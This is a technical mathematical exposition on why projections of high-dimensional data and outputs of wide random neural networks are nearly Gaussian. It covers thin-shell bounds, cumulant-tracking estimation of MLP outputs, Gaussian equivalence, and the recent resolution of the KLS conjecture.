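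Most projections of the simplex are still nearly normal. The d + 1 projected values are √(d+1) times the coordinates of a random unit vector whose coordinates sum to zero. A histogram of the coordinates of one random point on a sphere is close to a normal curve, and *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) proves an explicit bound on the difference.

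Normal-looking projections are therefore weak evidence about the data as a whole. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, warn against believing that data are jointly normal just because several projections look normal.

### The proof

Choose a function g of one variable with Lipschitz constant L, and for each direction θ let

F(θ) = E g(x·θ),

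where the mean is over the data. If x·θ were standard normal, F(θ) would equal E g(Z) for a standard normal Z. The proof shows that F(θ) is close to this value for most θ.

The function F is itself Lipschitz. For two directions θ and θ′,

|F(θ) − F(θ′)| ≤ L·E|x·(θ − θ′)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖,

because identity covariance gives x·(θ − θ′) a standard deviation of ‖θ − θ′‖. This holds even if x takes only a few values.

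Since θ is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere, Lévy's inequality applies to F. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, F(θ) is within 0.05 of its median for all but about 7.5 in a million directions. Nearly all projections therefore give g nearly the same mean.

We can find that common value by averaging F over all directions. For a fixed x and a random θ, the projection x·θ has the same distribution as ‖x‖u₁, where u₁ is one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere. The average of F is therefore E g(‖x‖u₁), with the expectation over both x and u₁. Replacing ‖x‖ by √d changes this average by at most Lε, and √d·u₁ is nearly normal by the Maxwell–Poincaré fact.

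The last step extends the result from test functions to probabilities. The function that is 1 up to a threshold s and 0 beyond it is not Lipschitz, so the proof replaces the jump with a ramp of width δ, which has Lipschitz constant L = 1/δ. A wider ramp approximates the probability less accurately, and a steeper one weakens the bound from Lévy's inequality. Choosing δ to balance these errors produces the terms √ε and d^(−1/8). Checking about 1/δ thresholds is enough, because a distribution function never decreases, so its values at neighboring thresholds bound its values between them.

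These exponents are weak. In 10,000 dimensions, d^(−1/8) is 0.32, so the bound is of no practical use. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze used Fourier analysis to replace the right-hand side with essentially ε² log d, which is about 0.0009 in the same dimension for ε = 0.01.

In this proof, concentration produces a Gaussian shape only in combination with the thin-shell property and the Maxwell–Poincaré fact. Lévy's inequality shows that projections along most directions have nearly the same distribution, and the other two show that this distribution is approximately Gaussian.

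### Convex bodies

In the early 2000s, several mathematicians conjectured that every convex body, rescaled to identity covariance, has nearly normal projections in most directions. Klartag proved this for all isotropic log-concave distributions in *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets* (2007). Convexity replaces the independence assumption of the classical central limit theorem. The main task was to prove that each of these distributions has most of its mass in a thin spherical shell.

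The original bound on the distance from normal was a constant times √(log log d / log d). Even without the constant, this is 0.49 for d = 10,000 and still 0.15 for d = 10^100. Better thin-shell bounds improved the rate. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (Klartag and Joseph Lehec, 2025) proves that the width of the shell stays bounded as d grows. *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, 2026) presents a proof, found by GPT-5.6 Pro, that the variance of ‖x‖² is at most 8d, and 8 is the best possible constant. In 10,000 dimensions, the length of x therefore differs from 100 by at most 2.8 in root mean square.

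*Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) uses these estimates to prove that the Kolmogorov distance between a typical projection and a normal distribution is at most a constant times 1/d. No faster rate holds for all convex bodies, because the cube is a counterexample. *The Optimal Rate in the Averaged Random-Marginal Central Limit Theorem* (Hu, 2026) proves the same rate for the Wasserstein distance.

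This is faster than the classical rate of 1/√d because random directions have coefficients of both signs. Suppose the coordinates of x are independent exponential variables shifted to have mean 0. Each has skewness 2, so the skewness of x·θ is 2(θ₁³ + … + θ_d³). In 10,000 dimensions it is 0.02 if all the coefficients are equal. In a random direction the positive and negative cubes mostly cancel, so the skewness is typically below 0.001.

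Klartag's proof starts from an exact formula. For each θ, square the gap between the distribution function of x·θ and Φ, and integrate over all thresholds. The average of this quantity over directions is

(m/2) · (2E‖x − z‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖z − z′‖),

where x′ is an independent copy of x, z and z′ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and m, about 0.8/√d, is the mean of |u₁|. The average is small if the distances between data points, between Gaussian points, and from one kind to the other nearly balance.

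To estimate the formula, we write each squared distance as 2d(1 + u) and expand √(1 + u) in powers of u. The terms up to u² cancel because each depends on at least one of the two points only through its mean and covariance, which are the same for x and z. The cubic term depends on the third moments of x, and the remainder depends on how much the distances vary. By the thin-shell estimates and a related bound on third moments, both are of order 1/d². The average squared gap is therefore of order 1/d², so the gap is typically of order 1/d.

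Klartag notes that no fixed direction gives a nearly Gaussian projection for every convex body. But if the density stays the same when any coordinate changes sign, the direction with equal coefficients always does.

### Data with varying lengths

Klartag also gives an example without a thin shell. Let x be a random point on one of two spheres, chosen by a coin flip, with squared radii d/2 and 3d/2. The covariance is the identity, but every projection is approximately an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variances 1/2 and 3/2.

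This mixture does not approach a normal distribution as d grows, although the difference might not be visible in a histogram. The Kolmogorov distance between the two is only about 0.02. The tails differ much more, with the mixture falling more than four standard deviations from its mean about nine times as often as a normal variable.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma show in *A concentration theorem for projections* that, in general, most projections are close to a mixture of normal distributions whose variances follow the distribution of ‖x‖²/d. When the data have identity covariance, the excess kurtosis of that mixture is three times the variance of ‖x‖²/d, so variation in ‖x‖ makes the tails of a typical projection heavier than a Gaussian's.

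Projections of sparse data can be non-Gaussian even in high dimensions. Dümbgen and Zerial consider vectors whose coordinates are independently √d with probability λ/d and otherwise 0. Then ‖x‖²/d equals the number of non-zero coordinates, which approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. For λ = 1, about 37 percent of the vectors are exactly zero, so every projection has a spike at 0, however large d is.

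Dümbgen and Zerial also prove that most projections approach one common distribution if and only if two conditions hold. As d grows, the distribution of ‖x‖²/d must converge, and the inner product of two independent data points, divided by d, must go to zero. The limit is then the mixture above, which is standard normal exactly when ‖x‖²/d tends to 1.

The condition on inner products can fail when the data form widely separated clusters. Suppose each point is +√d·v or −√d·v plus a standard Gaussian vector, where v is a fixed unit vector. The covariance is then far from the identity, because the variance along v is d + 1. The projection onto a direction θ has two clusters centred at ±a, where a = √d·(v·θ), and each cluster has standard deviation 1. The histogram has two peaks when |a| exceeds 1. Over random directions a is nearly standard normal, so this happens for about 32 percent of them.

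### Exceptional directions

Even when the theorem applies, some directions may be far from normal. For a cube with identity covariance, Klartag gives a bound on the Kolmogorov distance that is proportional to

θ₁⁴ + … + θ_d⁴.

This sum is about 3/d for a random direction, or 0.0003 in 10,000 dimensions. Along an axis it is 1, and the projection is uniform.

Clusters can also produce exceptional directions. Suppose two clusters are closer together than those above, with centres at ±3v. Rescaling the data to identity covariance moves the centres to ±0.95v and reduces each cluster's standard deviation along v from 1 to 0.32. A projection onto v then has two clearly separate peaks. A typical direction in 10,000 dimensions has an inner product of only about 0.01 with v, so the centres project to about ±0.0095 and the histogram looks Gaussian. The theorem holds for these data, but v, the direction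 that reveals the clusters, is an exception.

A random search would not find that direction. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in a million directions have an inner product with v of at least 0.5 in absolute value, by the bound on spherical coordinates that precedes Lévy's inequality. In 10,000 dimensions, the fraction is below 10^−600.

In 1974, Jerome Friedman and John Tukey proposed looking for structure in projections. Their method, which became known as projection pursuit, searches for directions whose histograms look least normal. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) credits Peña and Prieto with using minimum kurtosis to separate clusters. In the example, the excess kurtosis is −1.6 along v, but only about −0.00000002 in a direction whose inner product with v is 0.01. A search that starts from a random direction therefore has almost no signal to follow unless the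 data set is enormous.

A search over projections can also find structure that the distribution does not have. Suppose we draw 5,000 standard Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions and give each a random label of +1 or −1. There are more weights than equations, so some weight vector w satisfies w·x = label for every point. The shortest such w has a squared length of about 5,000/(10,000 − 5,000) = 1. Along this direction, the histogram of the 5,000 points consists of two spikes at −1 and +1, but for new points from the same distribution w·x is exactly normal, with variance about 1.

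*Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (2022) recounts Diaconis and Freedman's general result for Gaussian data. Even the least normal projection approaches a normal distribution if the number of points grows much faster than the dimension, but some projections stay non-normal if the two grow in proportion. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) studies which of these non-normal projections an efficient algorithm can find.

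Training a network also selects directions. Each output of the last layer is a projection of the network's features onto a learned weight vector, plus a constant. If a linear classifier learns to separate the two clusters, its weight vector points along v or close to it, so its output has two peaks no matter how many dimensions the data have. Contrastive training, the subject of a later section, usually gives all feature vectors the same length, which makes the shell exact but does not make the learned weights typical directions.

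## Why do networks with random weights have nearly Gaussian outputs?

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its last layer projects the features onto a random direction. If the network is wide, its outputs are nearly Gaussian, whether we fix the input and draw the weights or fix the weights and draw the inputs. In both cases, this happens because a wide layer adds up many small terms.

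### One hidden layer

Fix an input x and draw all weights independently with mean 0. With n hidden units and no biases, the output is

f(x) = (w₁τ(u₁·x) + … + w_nτ(u_n·x)) / √n,

where u_j holds the weights into unit j, w_j is the weight out of it, and τ is the activation function. Each term has its own weights, so the n terms are independent. They also have the same distribution, with mean 0. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes f(x) approach a normal variable as n grows. Radford Neal published this argument in 1996.

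Because x is fixed, it doesn't matter how steeply f changes with x, and τ can even be discontinuous. The input can also be a single number. If x = 1 and each weight is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then tanh(u_j) is always 0.76 or −0.76, and f(1) is 0.76 times a sum of n random signs divided by √n, which is nearly normal for large n. But the network needs to be wide, even if its input is high-dimensional. A network with one hidden unit, Gaussian weights and a million inputs has the output w₁ tanh(u₁·x), whose density is infinite at zero, unlike a Gaussian's.

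*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) separates the effects of the weights, the activation function, and the sum over units. With Gaussian weights, each u_j·x is exactly normal at every width. Applying the activation function makes the result non-normal, but the sum over units is approximately normal.

The argument also works for several inputs at once. Any weighted sum of f(x) and f(x′) is again a sum of n independent terms, so the two values are jointly normal in the limit. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly normal is called a Gaussian process, and most of the literature uses that name for the wide limit.

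### More layers

In a deeper network, the units of the second hidden layer all depend on the same first layer, so they are not independent. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless extended the Gaussian limit to many layers, and Hanin (2021) proved it under weaker conditions in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*.

Hanin first holds every layer but the last fixed. Each output is then a sum of n independent terms, and its variance is

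S = (C/n) · (τ(z₁)² + … + τ(z_n)²),

where z_j is the input to unit j of the last hidden layer and C/n is the variance of each weight. If S were constant, the output would be nearly normal by the central limit theorem. At finite width S depends on the earlier weights, but it is an average over n units. Hanin proves that the units are only weakly correlated, so a law of large numbers holds and S approaches a constant. Two outputs of the same network share S, so they become independent only in the limit. Neal's thesis, as Hanin points out, had wrongly called them independent at every width.

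Hanin's theorem allows any activation function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial, including τ(z) = z³, which is not Lipschitz. The weights can have any distribution with mean 0 and finite moments, but the biases must be normal, because the last layer adds a single bias to each output, with no averaging to make it normal. In simulations with 3 and 9 hidden layers, *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) found that the output histograms approached a normal curve as the network grew, even with the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, as the activation.

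Weights with infinite variance can lead to non-Gaussian limits, as in several studies cited by Balasubramanian and Ross (2025) in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) constructs random networks whose infinite-width limit is Gaussian for some weight distributions but not for others.

### How fast the error shrinks

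With Gaussian weights, the output is exactly normal given the earlier layers, which affect only its variance S. S typically differs from its mean by a fraction of order 1/√n. Values of S above the mean widen the output distribution and values below it narrow it, and to first order these effects cancel. The remaining deviation from a Gaussian is proportional to the variance of S, which is of order 1/n.

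For one hidden layer, expanding the normal density in S gives a total variation distance from the normal of about 0.175 times the variance of S/E[S]. If each u_j·x has variance 1, this distance is about 0.11/n for tanh and 0.9/n for ReLU, so a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units is within about 0.001 of normal.

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, proved upper and lower bounds of order 1/n on the total variation distance for a single input at any fixed depth. For several inputs at once, they proved an upper bound of order 1/√n and conjectured 1/n. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved the 1/n bound for several inputs, provided the limiting covariance matrix is invertible.

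These rates improve on bounds from more general tools. Bordino and colleagues apply the second-order Poincaré inequality to the Gaussian weights and obtain an error bound of order 1/√n for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. For tanh, their bound is about 27/√n. It gives no information below a width of about 750, and at width 10,000 it is 0.27, while the actual distance is about 0.00001. For deep networks, *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* bounds the error by a sum over layers, where each layer contributes a multiple of 1/√(its width).

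Without Gaussian weights, the output is no longer exactly normal given the earlier layers, and the proofs become harder. Balasubramanian and Ross's bound for general weights shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6) with one hidden layer and n^(−1/36) with two. At the second rate, halving the bound requires a network about 70 billion times as wide. They suspect that their method is partly responsible for these slow rates. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a rate of 1/√n at any fixed depth, for Lipschitz activations and weights with enough finite moments. The Lipschitz condition here limits how errors grow from layer to layer and is unrelated to concentration over inputs.

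### Depth makes the tails heavier

All of these rates hold the depth fixed while the width grows. For a ReLU network without biases, the effect of depth has an exact formula. Each hidden layer multiplies the variance S by an independent random factor. With the usual weight variance of 2/n, this factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L hidden layers of width n, the excess kurtosis of the output over random weights is therefore

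3 · ((1 + 5/n)^L − 1).

| Hidden layers L | Width 16 | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 32 | about 18,000 | 2.6 | 0.12 |

When the depth L is much smaller than the width n, the excess kurtosis is about 15L/n. If depth and width grow in proportion, it does not go to zero, so the outputs do not become normal. Celli's bound for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and one input is also of order L/n. For general activations and weights, Celli proves a normal limit only if the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ n. For a width of a million, that cube root is 2.7. Celli notes that this restriction is not sharp in several cases.

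Depth also changes how fast the far tails decay. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that, with Gaussian weights, a unit in hidden layer ℓ has tails of the form

P(|unit| ≥ t) ≤ a · exp(−b t^(2/ℓ))

for some constants a and b, and that no larger power of t would do. Tails of this kind are called sub-Weibull. In the first layer the power is 2, as for a normal variable. In the second it is 1, as for an exponential variable, and in the fourth the bound decays only like exp(−b√t).

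A network of width 1 shows where the power 2/ℓ comes from. If its ReLU units are active, the value in layer ℓ is a product of ℓ independent normal variables. The most likely way for the product to reach a large t is for every factor to be about t^(1/ℓ). Each factor is that large with probability about exp(−t^(2/ℓ)/2). Because the factors are independent, the probability that all ℓ are that large is about exp(−ℓt^(2/ℓ)/2).

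The theorem holds at every finite width, but this is compatible with a normal limit. As the width increases, more weights must be unusually large together to produce the same growth, so the heavy tail starts further from the centre and disappears in the limit. The theorem also requires an activation that grows in proportion to its input on at least one side, as ReLU does. With tanh, S is at most C, so the tails stay sub-Gaussian at every depth.

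*Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the result with a 100-layer network, in which the tails grow heavier from layer to layer. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) describe the tails more accurately in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, and also find that they are heavier in deeper layers.

### One random network, many inputs

The outputs of one network over many inputs can be distributed quite differently from its output at a fixed input over random weights, even if both distributions are Gaussian. In a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, scaled so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 over random weights, the outputs at two independent, high-dimensional Gaussian inputs have a correlation of about 0.68 over the weights. The correlation is high because ReLU units are never negative, so their averages are positive, and each layer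 makes the features of different inputs more alike. About 68 percent of the variance therefore comes from differences between networks in their mean output over all inputs, and only 32 percent comes from variation between inputs to the same network. The histogram of a single network's outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.57, and its centre may be well away from zero.

The shape of that histogram is a separate question, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) answer for Gaussian inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, including rare and dangerous outputs that random testing would miss. The paper aims to compute the mean output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, without running it on any input.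 To do this, the method has to track how far each layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian.

### Cumulants

A random variable's cumulants are a sequence of numbers that are all zero from the third on if the variable is Gaussian, so the later cumulants measure its departure from a Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the mean cube of the variable's deviation from its mean, and the fourth is the mean fourth power of that deviation, minus three times the squared variance. If the variance is 1, the third and fourth cumulants are the skewness and the excess kurtosis.

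Cumulants can also be defined jointly for several variables. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance, and the joint cumulant of three is the mean of the product of their deviations from their means. For jointly normal variables, all joint cumulants of order three or higher are zero.

To carry cumulants through a network, the method alternates between two steps, starting from a standard Gaussian input, whose only non-zero cumulants are its variances. The weight matrix is the easy step, because cumulants are linear in each variable. If Z = WX, then

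κ(Z_a, Z_b, Z_c) = Σ W_aj W_bk W_cl κ(X_j, X_k, X_l),

where κ is the joint cumulant and the sum runs over all j, k and l. The other orders work the same way.

The activation function is harder. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, centred and scaled to match each unit's own mean and variance. If the units' inputs Z_i are jointly normal, this gives

Cov(τ(Z_i), τ(Z_j)) = Σ_k a_k(i) a_k(j) Cov(Z_i, Z_j)^k / k!,

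where k runs from 1 upwards and a_k(i) is the mean of the k-th derivative of τ at Z_i. Two different units typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, so the first term or two are enough. For a unit paired with itself, the covariance is its variance, which does not shrink, and so every term counts. The method therefore computes the variances exactly, as one-dimensional integrals. Wu and colleagues also ran the method without this adjustment and a related one, and its error no longer fell as the networks got wider. If the Z_i are not jointly normal, the formula has extra terms that contain their higher cumulants.

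Wu and colleagues prove how fast the cumulants shrink with width for random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations. The skewness and excess kurtosis of a single unit's input Z_a are typically of order 1/n, and the joint cumulant of four different units is smaller, of order n^(−3/2). The random signs of the weights help keep the skewness small. The skewness of Z_a includes the sum over j of W_aj³κ₃(X_j), where κ₃ is the third cumulant. Each cubed weight is of order n^(−3/2), and n such terms with random signs add up to only about √n times one of them, so the sum is of order 1/n.

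The same bounds apply to the network's outputs, so for nearly all draws of the weights, a wide network of fixed depth has nearly normal outputs over Gaussian inputs. This proof doesn't use concentration of Lipschitz functions either, because polynomials of degree 2 or more are not Lipschitz.

### How well the normal approximation predicts

The method tracks cumulants up to order K. With K = 2 it treats every layer as jointly normal, and with K = 3 or 4 it corrects for departures from normality. In theory, the mean squared error of the estimated mean output falls like n^(−K), where n is the network's width. Experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers showed the same rate at large widths.

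Wu and colleagues compared the method with random sampling, which runs the network on many inputs and averages the outputs. They used averages over about 17 billion samples per network as the true means. At width 256, with the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

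They also estimated the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3. One baseline fitted a normal distribution to 5,695 samples of that input and computed the probability from the fit. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. With K = 3 and a similar amount of arithmetic, their method had a relative error below 30 percent even for probabilities of about 2 in a million, which are a hundred times too small to detect with that many samples.

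A small departure from normality can cause a large relative error in a tail estimate. Suppose a variable has skewness 0.05 and is otherwise as close to normal as possible. Its total variation distance from the normal is only about 0.006, but it exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 50 percent more often than a normal variable does.

The approximation can be very inaccurate in narrow, deep networks. Wu and colleagues tested widths from 16 to 256 with up to 12 hidden layers. The estimates were poor at small widths, especially in the deeper networks, and tracking more cumulants could make them worse. In some cases the mean squared error was more than ten times that of running the network on one random input. They conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width that also controls the excess kurtosis over random weights. For 12 layers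 of width 16 the ratio is 0.75, so higher orders bring little or no improvement. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it is an open question whether any method of this kind can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the estimates.

The method also depends on the weights being random. According to ARC, particular higher-order departures from normality can become much more important in a trained network, and the current algorithm doesn't track them.

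### Gaussian equivalence

A related result concerns random features models, which are networks in which only the last layer is trained. A fixed random matrix F and an activation function τ turn each input x into the features τ(Fx), and training fits a linear model to them. The features are not Gaussian even if x is, but in many such models the training and test errors are asymptotically the same as if the features were jointly normal with the same means and covariances. This property is called Gaussian equivalence, and *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) describes it as a surprising way around the features' non-Gaussian distribution.

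The covariance formula above explains which Gaussian features to use. Since covariances between different units are small, the first term of the sum dominates, and it is the covariance that a linear function of Fx would have. The remaining terms matter mainly for each unit's own variance. Each feature therefore acts like

c₀ + c₁ · (its entry of Fx) + c₂ · (independent normal noise).

For ReLU and entries of variance 1, c₀ is 0.40, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.30. About 27 percent of the feature's variance then acts as noise, even though the feature is an exact function of x.

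*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020), by Hong Hu and Yue Lu, proves the equivalence when the input dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples grow in proportion. The proof replaces the real feature vectors with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and shows that the training error hardly changes. Each replacement requires a central limit theorem to show that the model's output on that example is nearly normal. Concentration of measure is used separately, to show that nearly every draw of the large Gaussian matrix F has the properties the theorem needs, such as nearly perpendicular rows.

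The proof doesn't cover ReLU, though Hu and Lu expected the equivalence to hold for it and their simulations supported this. The proof also assumes that the columns of F are Gaussian, an assumption they believed they could relax.

Gaussian equivalence has a more basic limit when there is more data. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) finds that it fails under quadratic scaling, where the numbers of examples and features grow like the square of the input dimension. With that many features, a linear model on top of them can represent quadratic functions of the input, and with that many examples it can learn them. One such function is x₁², which is far from normal in any dimension. In the proportional regime there is too little data to learn such a function, so the quadratic part of each feature acts as noise.

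## Which input distributions make Lipschitz functions concentrate?

How strongly Lipschitz functions concentrate depends on the input distribution. The informal argument for Gaussian outputs starts from the claim that smooth functions of high-dimensional inputs concentrate. This is a theorem for standard Gaussian inputs, but high dimension alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, Lipschitz functions of a random vertex of a regular simplex in 10,000 dimensions need not concentrate at all. Some distributions guarantee tails as light as a Gaussian's, and a much larger class guarantees exponential tails. Others guarantee concentration only for convex functions, or not at all.

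### Strongly log-concave inputs

An input distribution with density e^(−V) is log-concave if V is convex. It is strongly log-concave with constant ρ > 0 if the second derivative of V is at least ρ in every direction at every point. The standard Gaussian has ρ = 1, and restricting it to any convex region keeps ρ at 1 or more.

Dominique Bakry and Michel Émery showed that such a distribution satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality,

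2ρ · Ent(e^g) ≤ E[‖∇g‖² e^g] for every smooth function g,

where Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − E[Y] log E[Y] measures how much a positive variable Y varies. Power (2026), in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, describes several routes to this inequality and notes that it always implies a Poincaré inequality, with Poincaré constant at most 1/ρ.

An argument due to Ira Herbst turns the inequality into a tail bound. Let f have mean 0 and Lipschitz constant L, put g = sf for a number s > 0, and let H(s) be the logarithm of E exp(sf). The left-hand side is then 2ρ(sH′(s) − H(s)) · E exp(sf), and the right-hand side is at most s²L² · E exp(sf). Dividing both by 2ρs² · E exp(sf) gives

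d/ds [H(s)/s] ≤ L²/2ρ.

As s goes to 0, H(s)/s goes to the mean of f, which is 0. So H(s) is at most s²L²/2ρ, and Markov's inequality gives

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ α) ≤ 2 exp(−ρα²/2L²).

This is the Gaussian theorem with L/√ρ in place of L, and again the dimension does not appear.

In 2000, Luis Caffarelli proved the stronger result that every strongly log-concave distribution is the image of a standard Gaussian vector under a map with Lipschitz constant at most 1/√ρ. Composing f with this map gives a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector, with constant at most L/√ρ. As with Gaussian inputs, f(x) therefore has the same distribution as an increasing function of one normal variable, with slope at most L/√ρ.

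A small ρ makes the guarantee weak, even if the input is exactly Gaussian. For a Gaussian input with covariance matrix C, ρ is 1/‖C‖. In the earlier example of 10,000 normal coordinates with correlation 1/2 between every pair, ρ is about 1/5,000. The sum of the coordinates divided by 100 has L = 1 and a standard deviation of about 71, which is half the typical distance of 141 between two random inputs.

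Strong log-concavity is sufficient for Lipschitz functions to concentrate, but not necessary. Power explains that several operations preserve the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. If independent blocks of coordinates each satisfy it, the whole vector does too, with the worst of their constants. Applying a map with Lipschitz constant L to the vector divides the constant by at most L². Multiplying the density by a factor that stays between two positive bounds also preserves the inequality, but worsens the constant by an amount that depends on the ratio of the bounds.

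Power's example is a density proportional to exp(λx² − x⁴), which has two peaks when λ > 0. The bounded-factor rule gives a constant of at least 2λ exp(−λ²), which is 0.74 for λ = 1 and 0.0007 for λ = 3. The constant for 10,000 independent coordinates with this density is the same as for one. Applying the bounded-factor rule to all 10,000 at once would instead give a guaranteed constant that shrinks like exp(−10,000λ²).

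### Why log-concavity alone gives only exponential tails

The exponential distribution, shifted to have mean 0, has variance 1 and a log-concave density. Its V is a straight line where the density is positive, so it has no curvature and ρ = 0. If the input's coordinates are independent and follow this distribution, f(x) = x₁ exceeds its mean by α with probability e^(−(α+1)). For α = 5 that is 0.25 percent, about 9,000 times the probability for a normal variable. This tail decays too slowly for any Gaussian bound to hold, so by Herbst's argument the distribution satisfies no logarithmic Sobolev inequality. It does satisfy a Poincaré inequality, with constant 4.

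A Poincaré inequality is enough for exponential tails. Let C_P be the Poincaré constant and let f again have mean 0. Applying the inequality to exp(sf/2) gives

E exp(sf) − (E exp(sf/2))² ≤ (C_P s²L²/4) · E exp(sf).

This bounds E exp(sf) in terms of E exp(sf/2). The same step bounds E exp(sf/2) in terms of E exp(sf/4), and so on. For s = 1/(L√C_P), the factors from all these steps multiply to about 1.72. By Markov's inequality, applied to f and to −f,

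P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ α) ≤ 3.44 exp(−α/(L√C_P)).

So for log-concave inputs everything depends on the size of C_P in high dimensions.

### The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits theorem

Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that C_P is bounded by a constant, the same in every dimension, for all isotropic log-concave distributions. They were studying random walks that pick a random point in a convex body or estimate its volume. Such a walk is slow if the body has a bottleneck, a small cross-section between two large parts. Mathematicians proved this KLS conjecture in October 2026. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, state it for an isotropic convex body K in three equivalent forms, where c and C are positive constants that depend on neither K nor its dimension:

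1. Every function f with mean 0 and L = 1 satisfies P(|f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct) for all t > 0.
2. Every smooth function satisfies Var f(x) ≤ C · E‖∇f(x)‖².
3. Any surface that cuts K into two parts has an area of at least c times the volume of the smaller part.

The third form is the original one. Up to a constant factor, a flat cut is as good as any curved one.

The equivalence relies on convexity. Consider a uniformly random point on two intervals of length 1, with a gap of 0.01 between them. The point lies within a range of 2.01, so a function with L = 1 varies by at most 2.01. But a function that is 0 on one interval and 1 on the other has variance 1/4 and zero gradient wherever the data lie, so no Poincaré inequality holds. Emanuel Milman proved that convexity rules out such cases.

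The theorem bounds C_P using a body's covariance instead of its diameter. An older bound, by Lawrence Payne and Hans Weinberger, is the squared diameter divided by π². For the isotropic solid cube in 10,000 dimensions, this bound is about 12,000, while the true value is 12/π², about 1.2, in every dimension. For a log-concave distribution that is not isotropic, C_P lies between the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and a constant times that eigenvalue. Linear functions are therefore the worst case up to a constant factor.

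### Thirty-one years of bounds

Let K_d be the largest value of √C_P among isotropic log-concave distributions in d dimensions. Under any of these distributions, a function with L = 1 has standard deviation at most K_d. Some papers bound the square of K_d instead, and others bound a geometric constant that is within fixed factors of K_d. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved that K_d grows no faster than √d. Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala improved the bound to order d^(1/4), and Yuansi Chen then proved one that grows more slowly than any positive power of d. Klartag and Lehec lowered it to order log⁵ d, and Klartag alone to order √log d.

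These improvements are asymptotic. If we ignore the unknown constants, log⁵ d is smaller than d^(1/4) only when d exceeds about 10³⁹, far beyond practical dimensions.

Thin-shell bounds improved over the same period. Applying the Poincaré inequality to ‖x‖² shows that its variance is at most 4C_P·d, so the KLS conjecture implies a variance of at most order d, which makes most projections of x nearly normal. Ronen Eldan proved a partial converse in 2013, showing that a thin-shell bound implies a bound on K_d, weakened by a power of log d.

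Klartag and Lehec proved the thin-shell bound in July 2025, with an unspecified constant. Klartag explains the method in lectures from that autumn. An exponential tilt of a distribution multiplies its density by e^(y·x), for a vector y, and rescales the total to 1. The noisy signal tx + W_t, where W_t is a Brownian path, gradually reveals a sample x, because the noise left after dividing by t shrinks as t grows. The proof runs this process for all tilts at once, using the same Brownian path. Samples from neighbouring tilts then end up close together, and the distance between them gives a bound on the variance of ‖x‖². That variance is 2d for a standard Gaussian vector and 0.8d for the solid cube. Independent exponential coordinates attain Chen and Klartag's 2026 bound of 8d.

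Letwin (2026), in *The KLS Constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, extended the sharp bound from ‖x‖² to every quadratic form. The Poincaré inequality holds for these functions with constant 2, which is again exact for exponential coordinates. This result limits the third moments of the distribution. Combined with Klartag's earlier method, it lowered the bound on K_d to log^(1/4) d in July 2026.

On 1 October 2026, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang posted a bound of order 4^(log* d) on the KLS constant. The function log* d is the number of times you take the logarithm of d before the result is at most 1. It is 3 for d = 10,000 and 4 for d = 10¹⁰⁰. Three days later, they improved the bound to a constant in a second version, *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (2026). Bizeul and colleagues also obtained a constant bound that month, building on a criterion from Song and Zhang's first version.

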